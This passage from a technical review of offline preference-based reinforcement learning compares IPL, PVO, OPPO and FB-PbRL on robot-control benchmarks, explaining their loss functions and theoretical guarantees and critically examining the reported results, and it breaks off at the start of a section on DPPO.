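| Hopper medium-expert | 74.5 ± 10.1 | 103.0 ± 5.6 | 69.0 ± 33.9 |
| Walker medium-replay | 59.9 ± 5.1 | 68.8 ± 5.6 | 71.3 ± 10.3 |
| Walker medium-expert | 108.5 ± 0.6 | 109.1 ± 1.3 | 110.1 ± 0.2 |
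| Cube, skilled operators | 97.6 ± 2.9 | 98.8 ± 2.3 | 91.8 ± 5.9 |
| Cube, mixed operators | 87.2 ± 5.3 | 90.0 ± 4.5 | 86.8 ± 6.0 |
| Can, skilled operators | 74.8 ± 2.4 | 76.4 ± 3.7 | 69.7 ± 5.9 |
| Can, mixed operators | 57.6 ± 5.0 | 53.6 ± 7.9 | 50.5 ± 6.5 |
| Average | 79.2 ± 4.8 | 83.7 ± 8.2 | 79.2 ± 9.1 |

IPL's average score is the same as Preference Transformer's and 4.5 points below the tuned baseline's. Most of that gap comes from the hopper medium-expert dataset. Without it, IPL averages 79.9 and the tuned baseline averages 81.0.

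IPL's main advantage is that its results vary less between seeds, which Hejna and Sadigh attribute to avoiding the error cascade. But the advantage over the tuned baseline also depends on a single dataset, hopper medium-replay, where the baseline's standard deviation is 35. Over the other seven datasets, the average standard deviation is 4.5 for IPL and 4.4 for the baseline. IPL avoided one very erratic result, which could matter a lot to someone who can train only once, but the table doesn't show that it is steadier in general.

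However, a later comparison favored the step-by-step reward model. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a new implementation of both methods on the four hopper and walker datasets, with the same human labels and five seeds. IPL averaged 68 with a standard deviation of about 15, and the step-by-step reward model averaged 78 with a standard deviation of about 13. IPL's results also depend on the algorithm used to learn $V$. When Hejna and Sadigh replaced IQL with XQL in their own code, IPL's average over the eight datasets fell to 73, and its standard deviation rose to 7.8, close to the two-stage baseline's 8.2.

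Hejna and Sadigh also concede that IPL can be unstable. The implicit reward changes whenever $Q$ or $V$ does, so the critic has to fit the labels and improve the policy at the same time, and each task disturbs the other. On some datasets, scores peaked early and then declined. They report that with early stopping IPL would beat Preference Transformer on hopper medium-replay, but finding the peak means running the policy in the simulator during training, which offline learning does not allow. IPL users don't have to decide when to stop training a reward model, but they may still not know when to stop training the critic and policy.

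### More labels and smaller networks

Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with the two-stage method on five MetaWorld robot-arm tasks, using scripted labels. The table gives the success rate (in percent) and its standard deviation across seeds (in percentage points), each averaged over the tasks.

| Labels per task | Two-stage success | IPL success | Two-stage deviation | IPL deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
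| 500 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 48.1 | 48.9 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 2,000 | 46.3 | 55.1 | 13.1 | 4.0 |
| 4,000 | 60.3 | 62.6 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

IPL does slightly worse than the two-stage method with the fewest labels and slightly better with the most. Its large lead at 2,000 labels comes mainly from the plate-sliding task, where the two-stage method dropped to 24% and IPL stayed at 55%. With 4,000 labels, IPL's largest lead was on the button-pressing task, where it succeeded in 90% of attempts and the two-stage method in 78%. These figures are the highest points on the average learning curves, so they don't reflect any decline late in training.

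*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports much less favourable results for IPL. It uses data recorded while online agents trained on eight MetaWorld tasks, and it reports the average of the last five policies instead of the best point in training. With 500 labels, IPL succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 40% for a plain reward model followed by IQL. With 1,000 labels, the rates were 30% and 44%. The difference was larger on drawer opening with 500 labels, where IPL succeeded in 19% of attempts and the reward model with IQL in 98%. IPL did better at pressing a button from above, with 35% against 10%.

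IPL's standard deviation across seeds in these tests was about twice that of the reward-model method. Part of this difference is an artefact, because the reward-model method scored close to 0% or 100% on several tasks, which leaves little room for variation. The recordings and the reporting rule both differ from Hejna and Sadigh's, so the results don't show which change hurt IPL more.

Hejna and Sadigh also present IPL as needing fewer parameters. In the main experiments it had 278,537, against 348,426 for the step-by-step two-stage method and 2,942,218 for Preference Transformer. They then shrank both IPL and the two-stage method to about 14,000 parameters. With 500 labels, the small IPL opened the drawer in 90% of attempts and the small two-stage method in 13%. On the button task, IPL succeeded in 66% of attempts and the two-stage method in 74%. The small IPL also beat the full-sized one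 on the drawer, which succeeded in 62% of attempts. The small IPL used a different algorithm, without a separate value network, so the number of parameters can't explain all of these differences.

### PVO: matching totals instead of single steps

Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, changed how the critic is trained but kept the reward model. Their method, PVO, is a two-stage method because it first fits a reward model $\hat r$ to the labels, although they describe it as optimising the value function directly. In their experiments, the reward model took less than a minute to train on 1,000 labels, while the critic and policy took more than two hours.

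Ordinary critics learn by temporal-difference (TD) training, which reduces the squared Bellman error at every recorded step. With a learned reward, this error is

$$b_t=Q(s_t,a_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})-\hat r(s_t,a_t).$$

When $b_t$ is zero, the critic's implicit reward equals the reward model's prediction for that step. Kang and Oh object that preference labels don't justify such precise targets. With $M$ labelled pairs, the standard statistical guarantee bounds only the error in the difference between two segments' total rewards, whose square shrinks on average in proportion to $1/M$. The guarantee doesn't bound the error at any single step, yet TD training makes the critic reproduce the predicted reward at every step.

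PVO's *value alignment loss* compares totals instead. For pairs of recorded segments, numbered by $n$, it is

$$L_{\text{VA}}=\sum_n\Big(\sum_t b^{\,n,0}_t-\sum_t b^{\,n,1}_t\Big)^2.$$

The loss is zero when the critic and the reward model agree on how far one segment's total exceeds the other's, even if they disagree about every step. In the earlier example, the hopper moves for one step and stands for the next, and the true rewards are 1 and 0. If the reward model swaps these rewards, a critic that implies the true ones has Bellman errors of $+1$ and $-1$. TD training gives this critic a loss of 2 and pushes it towards the reward model's mistake, whereas the two errors cancel in the value alignment loss.

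A critic that reproduces the mistake also gets a loss of zero on this segment, so the new loss doesn't identify the true rewards. Which critic training finds depends on the other segments and on the network's tendency to give similar values to similar states. Kang and Oh hypothesize that their loss spreads a reward error over the whole segment, whereas TD training can amplify it from one Bellman update to the next.

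IPL's loss also depends only on segment totals, but IPL compares them with the annotator's choices, while PVO compares them with the reward model's predictions. PVO can therefore train on any pair of recorded segments, because the reward model can score unlabelled ones. IPL's preference loss uses only labelled pairs. PVO's targets are also finite, so if the reward model predicts a lead of 2, a lead of 4 gives a higher loss than a lead of 2. That may be why PVO doesn't need IPL's penalty. The level of $Q$ and $V$ is still undetermined, but an equal shift in both cancels in $Q-V$, the only quantity that policy training uses.

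PVO takes the rest of its practical algorithm from IQL. It learns $V$ with the lopsided squared error and the policy with weighted cloning, and adds no settings of its own. It uses the value of the recorded next state instead of an average over possible next states. When Kang and Oh trained a model of the environment to estimate that average, success rates changed by about two points or less, in no consistent direction.

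### What PVO's guarantee requires

Kang and Oh prove that, with probability at least $1-p$, PVO's policy falls short of the best policy's value by at most $\varepsilon$ if the data contains

$$M=O\!\left(\frac{C^2\kappa^2\log(|\mathcal R|/p)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{labelled pairs}$$

and

$$N=O\!\left(\frac{C^2V_{\max}^2H^2\big[\log(|\mathcal P|H/p)+\log(|\mathcal F|/p)\big]}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{unlabelled pairs}.$$

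$\mathcal R$, $\mathcal P$ and $\mathcal F$ are the sets of reward functions, environment models and Q-functions the algorithm can choose from, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest value a Q-function can take. $H$ is again the length of a run, and $\kappa$ is large when one trajectory can be far better than another. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as much data of each kind, the same rate as in the bound of Pace and colleagues.

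The proof resembles the earlier derivation of the $2e/(1-\gamma)$ bound. PVO's policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state, so it is the best policy under the critic's own implicit reward. As before, one of the three differences is therefore zero or negative, and the other two depend on how wrong the implicit reward is along the runs of the best policy and of PVO's policy. The labels and the loss control this error only on recorded runs, so the proof uses the coverage number $C$ to convert the error on recorded runs into the error along the two policies' runs.

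This makes $C$ the weak point of the guarantee. It must be finite for every policy that some Q-function in $\mathcal F$ would produce, including bad ones, because the analysed algorithm uses no pessimism. In the earlier example of the wrongly rewarded crouch, the error on recorded pairs is zero, but a policy that crouches forever can lose almost all of the return. $C$ is then infinite, and the theorem gives no bound. APPO, an earlier method by the same authors, needs the data to cover only the best policy, but the number of unlabelled trajectories it requires grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$.

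The theorem also assumes that $\mathcal R$, $\mathcal P$ and $\mathcal F$ contain the true functions, that the algorithm learns a model of the environment, and that it minimises its losses exactly. The version Kang and Oh tested has no environment model. Imitating recorded actions gives its policy some of the conservatism that the analysed algorithm lacks.

### PVO's results

Kang and Oh ran PVO and IQL on the eight MetaWorld tasks from the *Listwise Reward Estimation* comparison, with 500 and 1,000 scripted labels and five seeds. Both methods used the same kind of reward model, an ensemble of three networks. On the recordings from online agents' training runs, PVO succeeded in 67.6% of attempts on average and IQL in 56.3%. PVO was ahead in 14 of the 16 combinations of task and label count. The gap was largest for pressing a button from above with 500 labels, where IQL succeeded in 19% of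 attempts and PVO in 57%.

On a second set of recordings, which mixes noisy expert behaviour with random behaviour, PVO averaged 70.5% and IQL 62.8%, but IQL was ahead in nine of the 16 cases and tied in one. Almost all of PVO's advantage came from the dial-turning task, where it reached 73% and 77% while IQL reached 14% and 27%. On the other seven tasks, the averages differed by one point.

PVO's results also varied slightly more between seeds than IQL's, with average standard deviations of 9.4 against 8.4 on the first set of recordings and 9.9 against 6.8 on the second. Kang and Oh call PVO robust because it rarely fails completely on a task where another method succeeds. Their results support that description, but they don't show that PVO gives more consistent scores across repeated runs of the same task. In a separate locomotion benchmark, PVO clearly beat IQL on a simulated cheetah,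 did worse on a walker and scored about the same on a four-legged robot.

PVO's lead over IPL is larger but harder to interpret. Kang and Oh list IPL at 26.9% on the first set of recordings, but they took that figure from the earlier comparison instead of running IPL themselves. The plain reward model with IQL averaged 42% in that comparison and 56% in their own runs, so some of PVO's 41-point lead probably comes from differences in implementation.

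In a more informative ablation, Kang and Oh replaced the TD loss with the value alignment loss in two other offline algorithms, XQL and TD3+BC, and ran all of them on the first set of recordings with 1,000 labels. Both algorithms improved substantially. PVO and IQL are a third such pair, since they share the same network design and update for $V$. The reward model learned in the same way in each comparison, so part of the damage in a two-stage method depends on how the critic uses the learned rewards and can be reduced without removing the reward model.

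The gains may come from better tolerance of reward errors, but training on whole segments also changes which steps enter each update, which might help the critic even when the rewards are correct. Running both losses on the benchmark's true rewards would separate the two explanations. If the value alignment loss helps by reducing the effect of reward errors, most of its advantage should disappear with the true rewards.

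## Conditioning the policy on a learned vector: OPPO and FB-PbRL

Unlike IPL and PVO, which change how the critic learns, OPPO (offline preference-guided policy optimisation) has no critic. Kang and colleagues turn each recorded trajectory into a short vector and train a policy to reproduce the trajectory from its vector. They use the preference labels to search for the vector that describes the most preferred behaviour. A later method, FB-PbRL, also represents the task as a vector, but it uses a form of critic that starts learning before any preference labels are available.

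### How OPPO trains

Training adjusts three things:

- an *encoder* $I_\theta$, a transformer that reads a trajectory $\tau$ and outputs a vector $z=I_\theta(\tau)$, with 8 numbers for the half-cheetah and 16 for the hopper and walker;
- a policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$, which resembles a Decision Transformer but receives $z$ in place of the return-to-go;
- a target vector $z^*$, which stands for an ideal trajectory that the annotator would prefer to every recorded one.

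The encoder and policy learn together from unlabelled trajectories. The encoder compresses a trajectory into $z$, and the policy has to recover the trajectory's actions from $z$ and the states. The loss is

$$L_{\text{HIM}}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\big[\ell(\tau,\tau_z)\big],\qquad z=I_\theta(\tau),$$

where $\tau_z$ is the policy's reconstruction and $\ell$ is a squared error. HIM stands for hindsight information matching. The full objective also asks the encoder to map $\tau_z$ back to $z$, but Kang and colleagues found the reconstruction term sufficient in practice. It amounts to behaviour cloning with a hint about which recording to copy.

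The labels are used in a *triplet loss*, which compares the target $z^*$ with the vector $z^+$ of the preferred trajectory and the vector $z^-$ of the rejected one.

$$L_{\text{PM}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(\lVert z^*-z^+\rVert-\lVert z^*-z^-\rVert+m,\;0\big)\big]$$

The margin $m$ is 1. If the preferred trajectory is at distance 12 from the target and the rejected one is at 14, the loss is zero. If the distances are 13.5 and 14, the loss is 0.5, and if they are 14 and 12, it is 3. Unlike the usual cross-entropy, this loss stops decreasing once the gap reaches the margin.

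Each round of training has two updates:

1. Draw some trajectories from the whole dataset and update the encoder and policy on $L_{\text{HIM}}+\alpha L_{\text{PM}}+\beta L_{\text{norm}}$. The last term limits the length of the vectors, and for most datasets $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$.
2. Draw some labelled pairs and update the encoder and $z^*$ on $L_{\text{PM}}$ alone.

At test time, the policy receives $z^*$. The preference loss affects behaviour by moving $z^*$ and changing how the encoder arranges trajectories around it, without changing the policy's weights. Because training finds $z^*$, the user doesn't have to choose a target return.

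### Is a scalar reward a bottleneck?

Kang and colleagues object to reward models partly because a reward is a single number. They call this number an *information bottleneck*, especially in tasks where the value of a step depends on what came before, and argue that a vector holds more information about the task. They also worry that a policy trained separately will exploit errors in the reward.

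But OPPO also reduces each trajectory to a single number, the distance $\lVert z^*-z\rVert$, and the preference loss depends on the two trajectories only through their distances. Kang and colleagues describe human judgement in the same way, with people first judging how similar each trajectory is to an ideal one and then comparing the two similarities. A reward model that scored whole trajectories could express any ranking that these distances produce.

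A reward function can also hold much more detail than a vector of 16 numbers, even though a reward model outputs only one number at a time. The model gives a number for every state and action, so a run of 1,000 steps gets 1,000 numbers.

In OPPO, a trajectory's score no longer has to be a sum of rewards for single steps. In principle, OPPO could rank a double backflip highly without assigning credit to individual steps. Preference Transformer also relaxes this restriction but still has a reward model, so the restriction comes from scoring steps in isolation, not from using scalars.

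The argument is more convincing when applied to the policy's input. A Decision Transformer receives a single return-to-go, and two recordings with the same return can show different gaits. A vector can specify which gait to copy. Even so, OPPO scored a total of 717.7 over nine D4RL datasets, close to the 714.5 of a Decision Transformer with the true reward. These tasks are unlikely to reveal an advantage from the vector, because both the scripted labels and the final scores come from sums of step rewards. Yang and colleagues later lengthened OPPO's vector to the 50 or 100 numbers used in their own method and saw no consistent improvement on a different set of tasks.

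OPPO's policy only imitates recordings, so it has no learned reward whose errors it could exploit. The search for $z^*$ can still go wrong. On hopper medium-expert, the nearest recorded trajectory is 12.4 away from $z^*$ and the farthest is 16.4, so at test time the policy receives a vector that isn't close to any it saw in training. Kang and colleagues also found that an expert trajectory was closer to $z^*$ than 98% of the recorded trajectories on hopper medium-expert, but closer than only 7% on walker medium-replay, where OPPO's distance therefore ranked most of the recordings above the expert.

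The target vector $z^*$ works fairly well anyway. When Kang and colleagues instead gave the policy the vector of the highest-return recording, the total score over nine datasets fell from 717.7 to 581.9, and with the vector of the lowest-return recording it fell to 448.9. On walker medium-replay, the three scores were 71.7, 55.7 and 6.8, in the same order, so the vector had a large effect on behaviour. On half-cheetah medium, whose recordings all come from one policy, the scores were all between 42 and 44.

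### OPPO's results

The main experiment used 50,000 scripted labels and three seeds. The closest two-stage comparison is a Decision Transformer with a learned reward, because it uses the same type of policy network as OPPO. It totalled 683.0, 34.7 points below OPPO. OPPO scored 41.8 points higher on the three hopper datasets and 2.4 higher on the half-cheetah, but 9.5 lower on the walker.

Two of the three hopper results are also noisy. OPPO led by 12 points on medium-expert and 16 on medium-replay, but the baseline's standard deviations there were 27 and 22, so with three seeds its averages are uncertain by about 16 and 13 points. OPPO's lead is clearly outside the noise only on hopper medium, where it scored 86.3 and the baseline scored 73.3.

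The baseline may also have been at a disadvantage. At test time, Kang and colleagues gave it the target return that the original Decision Transformer used with true rewards. Preference labels do not determine the level or scale of a learned reward, so the same target could have represented a quite different level of performance for a policy trained on learned returns.

With the human labels collected by Kim and colleagues, OPPO's lead was larger:

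| Dataset | IQL, true reward | Preference Transformer and IQL | OPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert | 73.6 ± 41.5 | 69.0 ± 33.9 | 107.8 ± 1.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 83.1 ± 15.8 | 84.5 ± 4.1 | 93.1 ± 1.3 |
| Walker medium-expert | 107.8 ± 2.0 | 110.1 ± 0.2 | 106.4 ± 1.1 |
| Walker medium-replay | 73.1 ± 8.1 | 71.3 ± 10.3 | 74.9 ± 0.7 |
| Cube, skilled operators | 96.8 ± 1.8 | 91.8 ± 5.9 | 94.7 ± 1.2 |
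| Cube, mixed operators | 86.8 ± 2.8 | 86.8 ± 6.0 | 98.7 ± 2.3 |
| Can, skilled operators | 74.5 ± 6.8 | 69.7 ± 5.9 | 75.3 ± 10.1 |
| Can, mixed operators | 56.3 ± 8.8 | 50.5 ± 6.5 | 86.7 ± 12.7 |
| Average | 81.5 | 79.2 | 92.2 |

OPPO's average is also above the 83.7 of Hejna and Sadigh's tuned two-stage baseline. But OPPO also beats IQL with the *true* reward by more than ten points, and by 30 on the can task with mixed operators. Avoiding reward errors can't explain this lead, because IQL with the true reward has none. OPPO's transformer policy also takes recent history as input, while IQL's policy takes only the current state, and this may matter when the data come from people of varying skill operating the robot arm. A Decision Transformer with a reward fitted to the same human labels would have separated the effect of using history from the effect of skipping the reward model, but Kang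 and colleagues don't report one.

Reducing the number of scripted labels from 50,000 to 500 lowered the hopper total from 283.1 to 250.9, which Kang and colleagues call robust. The score fell by only about three points on medium-expert, but on medium-replay it fell from 88.9 to 68.5, with a standard deviation of 22.8. With 1,000 scripted labels, the medium-replay score was even lower, at 60.4. With 500 *human* labels, it was 93.1, higher than with 50,000 scripted ones. The human labels may be more informative, but three seeds are too few to rule out chance.

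### What joint training contributes

In one experiment, Kang and colleagues stopped the preference loss from changing the encoder, so the labels could change only $z^*$. The medium-replay total over the three robots fell from 200.4 to 184.2. In this version, $z^*$ doesn't affect the encoder or the policy, so it could just as well be found after both have finished training. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing a single-phase method with a two-phase version of itself, with no reward model in either.

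Without joint training, OPPO's total over all nine datasets fell from 717.7 to 679.8, about the same total as the Decision Transformer with a learned reward. So without joint training, OPPO has no advantage over the two-stage baseline. As before, the hopper accounts for most of the change, about 32 of the 38 points lost.

In two-dimensional plots, cutting this gradient also disrupted the arrangement of trajectories by return on eight of the nine datasets. Even so, the scores fell surprisingly little. Kang and colleagues attribute the small drop to the search for $z^*$, which still found a useful vector. The small drop also fits the earlier finding that the vector hardly affects the policy on some datasets.

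### Successor measures

OPPO copies recorded behaviour and cannot propagate value back from one trajectory to another, so it will probably perform poorly when the data contains few good trajectories. FB-PbRL, Yang and colleagues' method, starts from a representation that can evaluate a policy under any reward.

A Q-function combines where a policy goes with how much reward it finds there. The *successor measure* describes only the first part. For a finite set of states, it is the expected discounted time that a policy spends in each state:

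$$M^\pi(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s'\}\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

As Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, explain, values then follow by multiplying these times by the rewards and adding up:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^\pi(s,a,s')\,r(s').$$

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) uses an environment small enough to work through by hand. An agent in state $s_0$ can stay there, move to $s_1$ or move to $s_2$, and it can never leave $s_1$ or $s_2$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and a policy that always moves from $s_0$ to $s_2$, the table gives the discounted time in each state after each possible first action. The last column gives the action's Q-value when the rewards in $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are 0, 0.5 and 1.

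| First action | Time in $s_0$ | Time in $s_1$ | Time in $s_2$ | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Move to $s_1$ | 1 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Move to $s_2$ | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Moving to $s_2$ has the highest Q-value, so the policy is already the best one for these rewards. If the rewards of $s_1$ and $s_2$ are swapped, the Q-values become 4.05, 9 and 4.5, so moving to $s_1$ is best. Computing these new Q-values doesn't require learning any of the times again. But the first row assumes that the agent goes to $s_2$ after waiting, so it no longer describes the best policy, and each new task may need its own table.

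### Turning a task into a vector

A full table is impossible for a robot with continuous states. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, approximate it as a product of two networks' outputs,

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s'),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of the recorded states. The *forward* vector $F$ describes where the policy will go, and the *backward* vector $B$ describes the state it reaches. The vector $z$ identifies the task, and the reward determines it:

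$$z=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big].$$

Substituting the product into the formula for $Q$ gives

$$Q(s,a)=F(s,a,z)^\top z,\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

So if the factorisation is exact, one average over recorded states is enough to select the best policy for a new reward, with no further training.

In the three-state example, we can leave out $\rho$ and use plain sums. With three numbers per vector, $B$ can give each state its own coordinate. Then $z$ is the list of rewards, and the rows of the table are the forward vectors. If each vector has only two numbers, which represent $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, then $z=(0.5,0)$ and the reward for staying in $s_0$ is lost. The policy moves to $s_1$ and earns 5.5, although staying would have earned 10.

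Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that any reward uncorrelated with $B$ counts as zero. Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact factorisation for every reward needs at least as many dimensions as there are state–action pairs. With fewer, the error in the Q-values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. The dimension of a task vector therefore limits which rewards it can represent, a more direct restriction than a scalar reward function imposes.

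The networks learn $F$ and $B$ from recorded steps without rewards, using a Bellman equation for time instead of reward. In this equation, the discounted time from the current state is the present step plus $\gamma$ times the discounted time from the next state. During this pre-training, Yang and colleagues draw half the task vectors at random and the other half from the backward vectors of recorded states.

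Learning is less stable than for an ordinary critic with a fixed policy, because $F$ defines the policy and the policy determines what $F$ should be. In Zheng and colleagues' three-state test, the method still had clear errors after 100,000 updates, while a version with a fixed policy reduced its errors almost to zero.

### From preferences to a task vector

The formula for $z$ uses rewards, which preference labels don't supply. Fitting a reward model first would supply them, but it would bring back the errors of the two-stage method. Yang and colleagues instead use the labels directly to search for $z$.

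They assume that the reward is linear in the backward features, $r(s)=B(s)^\top\psi$. Substituting this into the formula for the task vector gives

$$z=H\psi,\qquad H=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[B(s)B(s)^\top\big].$$

If $H$ is invertible, each reward of this form has exactly one task vector. Write $b^+$ and $b^-$ for the average backward vectors of the preferred and rejected segments. If the difference in summed rewards is divided by the segment length, the Bradley–Terry loss for one pair becomes

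$$L_{\text{pref}}(z)=\log\!\Big(1+\exp\!\big(-z^\top H^{-1}(b^+-b^-)\big)\Big).$$

Pre-training includes a penalty that keeps $H$ close to the identity matrix, so $H^{-1}$ has almost no effect. Suppose $b^+=(0.8,0.1)$, $b^-=(0.2,0.5)$ and $z=(1,1)$. The formula then gives the preferred segment a probability of 55%. Changing $z$ to $(2,0)$ raises it to 77%, because the preferred segment has a higher value for the first feature and a lower value for the second.

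With the features frozen, this is a logistic regression on $z$. The loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Training the features at the same time makes the problem non-convex. This guarantee also doesn't fully cover the practical algorithm, which rescales $z$ to a fixed length after every update, because vectors of a fixed length form a sphere, which is not a convex set.

The practical loss also replaces the inner products with cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. Two similarities can differ by at most 2, so at the standard temperature of 1 the predicted probability can't exceed about 88%. Bounding the similarities prevents the runaway growth that IPL needs a penalty to control.

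FB-PbRL's search for the vector $z$ is mathematically the same as fitting a linear reward model on frozen features, although the method has no separate reward network. Yang and colleagues use this equivalence in their proof, and the implied reward of a state is $B(s)^\top H^{-1}z$. Overfitting to a small set of labels should be less likely, because the labels have to determine only 50 or 100 numbers instead of a whole network, and the features come from millions of unlabelled steps.

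### Joint fine-tuning

The vector found in this way can lie far from the backward vectors of the labelled segments. Pre-training also spreads the networks' capacity over many tasks. Yang and colleagues therefore follow it with a fine-tuning phase that updates everything for one task. Each round does the following:

1. Update $F$ and $B$ on recorded steps, using the Bellman loss for the current $z^*$ and the penalty on $H$.
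2. Update $B$ and $z^*$ on a batch of preference labels.
3. Update the policy to choose actions with a high $F(s,a,z^*)^\top z^*$, and rescale $z^*$.

FB-PbRL is a direct method with two phases. The first phase uses no labels. The second fits the preference labels and trains the policy in the same loop, whereas the two-stage method fits the labels before it trains the policy.

As in OPPO, the labels change both the target vector and the space around it. It is harder to tell here whether changing the space helps. Yang and colleagues report lower returns on two tasks when the weight of the preference loss is zero. But in one of the two versions of their pseudocode, this weight also scales the update of $z^*$, so setting it to zero may also have stopped $z^*$ from being updated.

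### FB-PbRL against other methods

For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues used recordings of an agent rewarded for finding unfamiliar states. The recordings contain little skilled behaviour and include five million steps from each of four environments: a cheetah, a walker, a quadruped and a point that navigates a maze. Each method had 2,000 scripted labels on 200-step segments.

The table gives returns averaged over four tasks per environment, out of a maximum of 1,000 per task. OPRL (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) and LiRE (*Listwise Reward Estimation*) are two-stage methods. DPPO (An and colleagues) is a direct method. "Fitted reward" is the same forward–backward design trained with a separate Bradley–Terry reward model.

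| Environment | OPRL | LiRE | DPPO | OPPO | Fitted reward | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 276 | 313 | 202 | 251 | 537 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 232 | 242 | 247 | 601 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 379 | 309 | 569 | 714 | 663 | 847 |
| Point maze | 337 | 102 | 16 | 24 | not reported | 69 | 571 |

FB-PbRL with fine-tuning has the highest average in all four environments, but a version that fits a reward model first achieves much of the same lead. On the cheetah, that version beats the best two-stage baseline by 224 points, and FB-PbRL beats it by 309. The corresponding leads are 347 and 509 on the walker, and 83 and 216 on the quadruped. The forward–backward networks seem to make better use of exploratory data than IQL or imitation does, with or without a reward model.

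The remaining gain, between 85 and 162 points, is better evidence for using the labels directly. But FB-PbRL was trained for four million updates in total, compared with three million for the version with a fitted reward, and the two used different losses during fine-tuning. The gain therefore can't be attributed solely to omitting the reward model.

Yang and colleagues also replaced their preference loss with a triplet loss like OPPO's. Average scores fell by 6 to 11 percent, to 587 on the cheetah, 716 on the walker and 754 on the quadruped. These scores are still far above OPPO's, so the choice of preference loss explains only a small part of the difference between the two methods.

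In another comparison, FB-PbRL was given 2,000 preference labels on segments drawn from 10,000 recorded steps, while the other methods received true rewards for the same number of steps. FB-PbRL averaged 645 on the cheetah, 699 on the walker, 826 on the quadruped and 501 in the maze. The original forward–backward method with true rewards scored 386, 720, 562 and 399, so it did better only on the walker. Preferences aren't more informative than true rewards, so FB-PbRL's advantage on the other tasks probably comes from a million extra fine-tuning updates on each task, which the other methods didn't get. Fine-tuning with true rewards would show how much performance is lost by using preference labels instead.

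With its extra training, FB-PbRL took 68.5 hours on four walker tasks, including 18.5 hours of shared pre-training, compared with 44 hours for OPRL. More tasks would not close this gap if every run lasted a million updates, because FB-PbRL's fine-tuning alone took 12.5 hours per task and OPRL's whole procedure took 11. Yang and colleagues point out that FB-PbRL overtook its strongest baseline after about an hour of fine-tuning, so stopping early could make it the faster method.

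### Few labels and noisy labels

Cutting the number of labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered FB-PbRL's average return on the quadruped by about 10%. On the walker, with fewer than 500 labels, FB-PbRL fell below Proto Successor Measure, a related pre-trained method that received true rewards, by no more than 10%.

It also tolerated some wrong labels. When Yang and colleagues corrupted up to 20% of them, the quadruped's scores declined gradually but stayed above those the other preference methods reached with clean labels. The walker's scores changed little until the noise reached 20%. The corruption was milder than reversing a fifth of the labels, because it turned some clear preferences into ties.

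The tests with human labels are harder to interpret. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, DPPO scored 76.3 with recordings of people, FB-PbRL 70.2 and LiRE 4.5. With recordings from a cloned policy, FB-PbRL scored 89.0, DPPO 75.1 and LiRE 14.4. On a button-pressing task, FB-PbRL succeeded in 71.2% of attempts, about the same as LiRE's 70.0%, while DPPO succeeded in 50.4%.

For the pen task, Yang and colleagues found that 60% of the human labels for the first dataset and 55% for the second contradicted the benchmark's reward, so reversing every label would have improved agreement. The annotators may have been judging something other than the reward, but high scores under that reward can hardly come from following their labels closely. FB-PbRL also needed extra encoders and an imitation component to work on this task, and imitation may explain much of its score.

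### When the reward doesn't fit the features

FB-PbRL's derivation assumes that the reward is a linear function of the learned features. Yang and colleagues tested this by using linear regression to predict the true rewards from the frozen features. The mean squared error ranged from 0.0004 to 0.058 over 16 tasks, which they consider strong support for the assumption.

An average error can be small even when the fit is bad in the places that matter. The smallest error, 0.0004, was for reaching the bottom-right room of the maze, where FB-PbRL scored only 6 out of 1,000. Almost none of the recordings reach that room, so predicting zero reward everywhere would also give a tiny error. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to this lack of coverage, which the regression can't detect. The largest error, 0.058, was for the walking cheetah, and it means that a typical prediction is off by about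 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem with known rewards, so errors can't come from annotators or a reward model. The usual way to find a task vector is a least-squares fit, which gives the most weight to the most common states. If high-reward states are rare, the fit can underestimate their rewards and produce a poor policy. Tu and colleagues adjusted the vector to widen the gap between high- and low-reward states while staying close to the least-squares solution. This improved performance on 18 of 20 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, the benchmark from which Yang and colleagues took their four environments. With forward–backward features, it raised the success rate in a medium-sized AntMaze task from 77.5% to 88.8%.

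These results suggest one reason why searching for the vector with preference labels may work better than fitting a reward model first. The preference loss favours vectors that order segments correctly, whereas the averaging formula has the least-squares fit's bias towards common states. Neither approach can recover parts of the reward that the features leave out.

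## Scoring a policy by its distance from preferred behaviour: DPPO

Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO), the method of An and colleagues, compares the policy's actions with the recorded ones and scores the policy higher for being closer to preferred segments than to rejected ones. Unlike OPPO and FB-PbRL, it doesn't use the labels to find a vector that steers the policy, and it has no critic. An and colleagues had found that learned rewards matched the true ones poorly. They argued that predicting the preference itself is easier, because each label gives the right answer directly.

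### Distance and score

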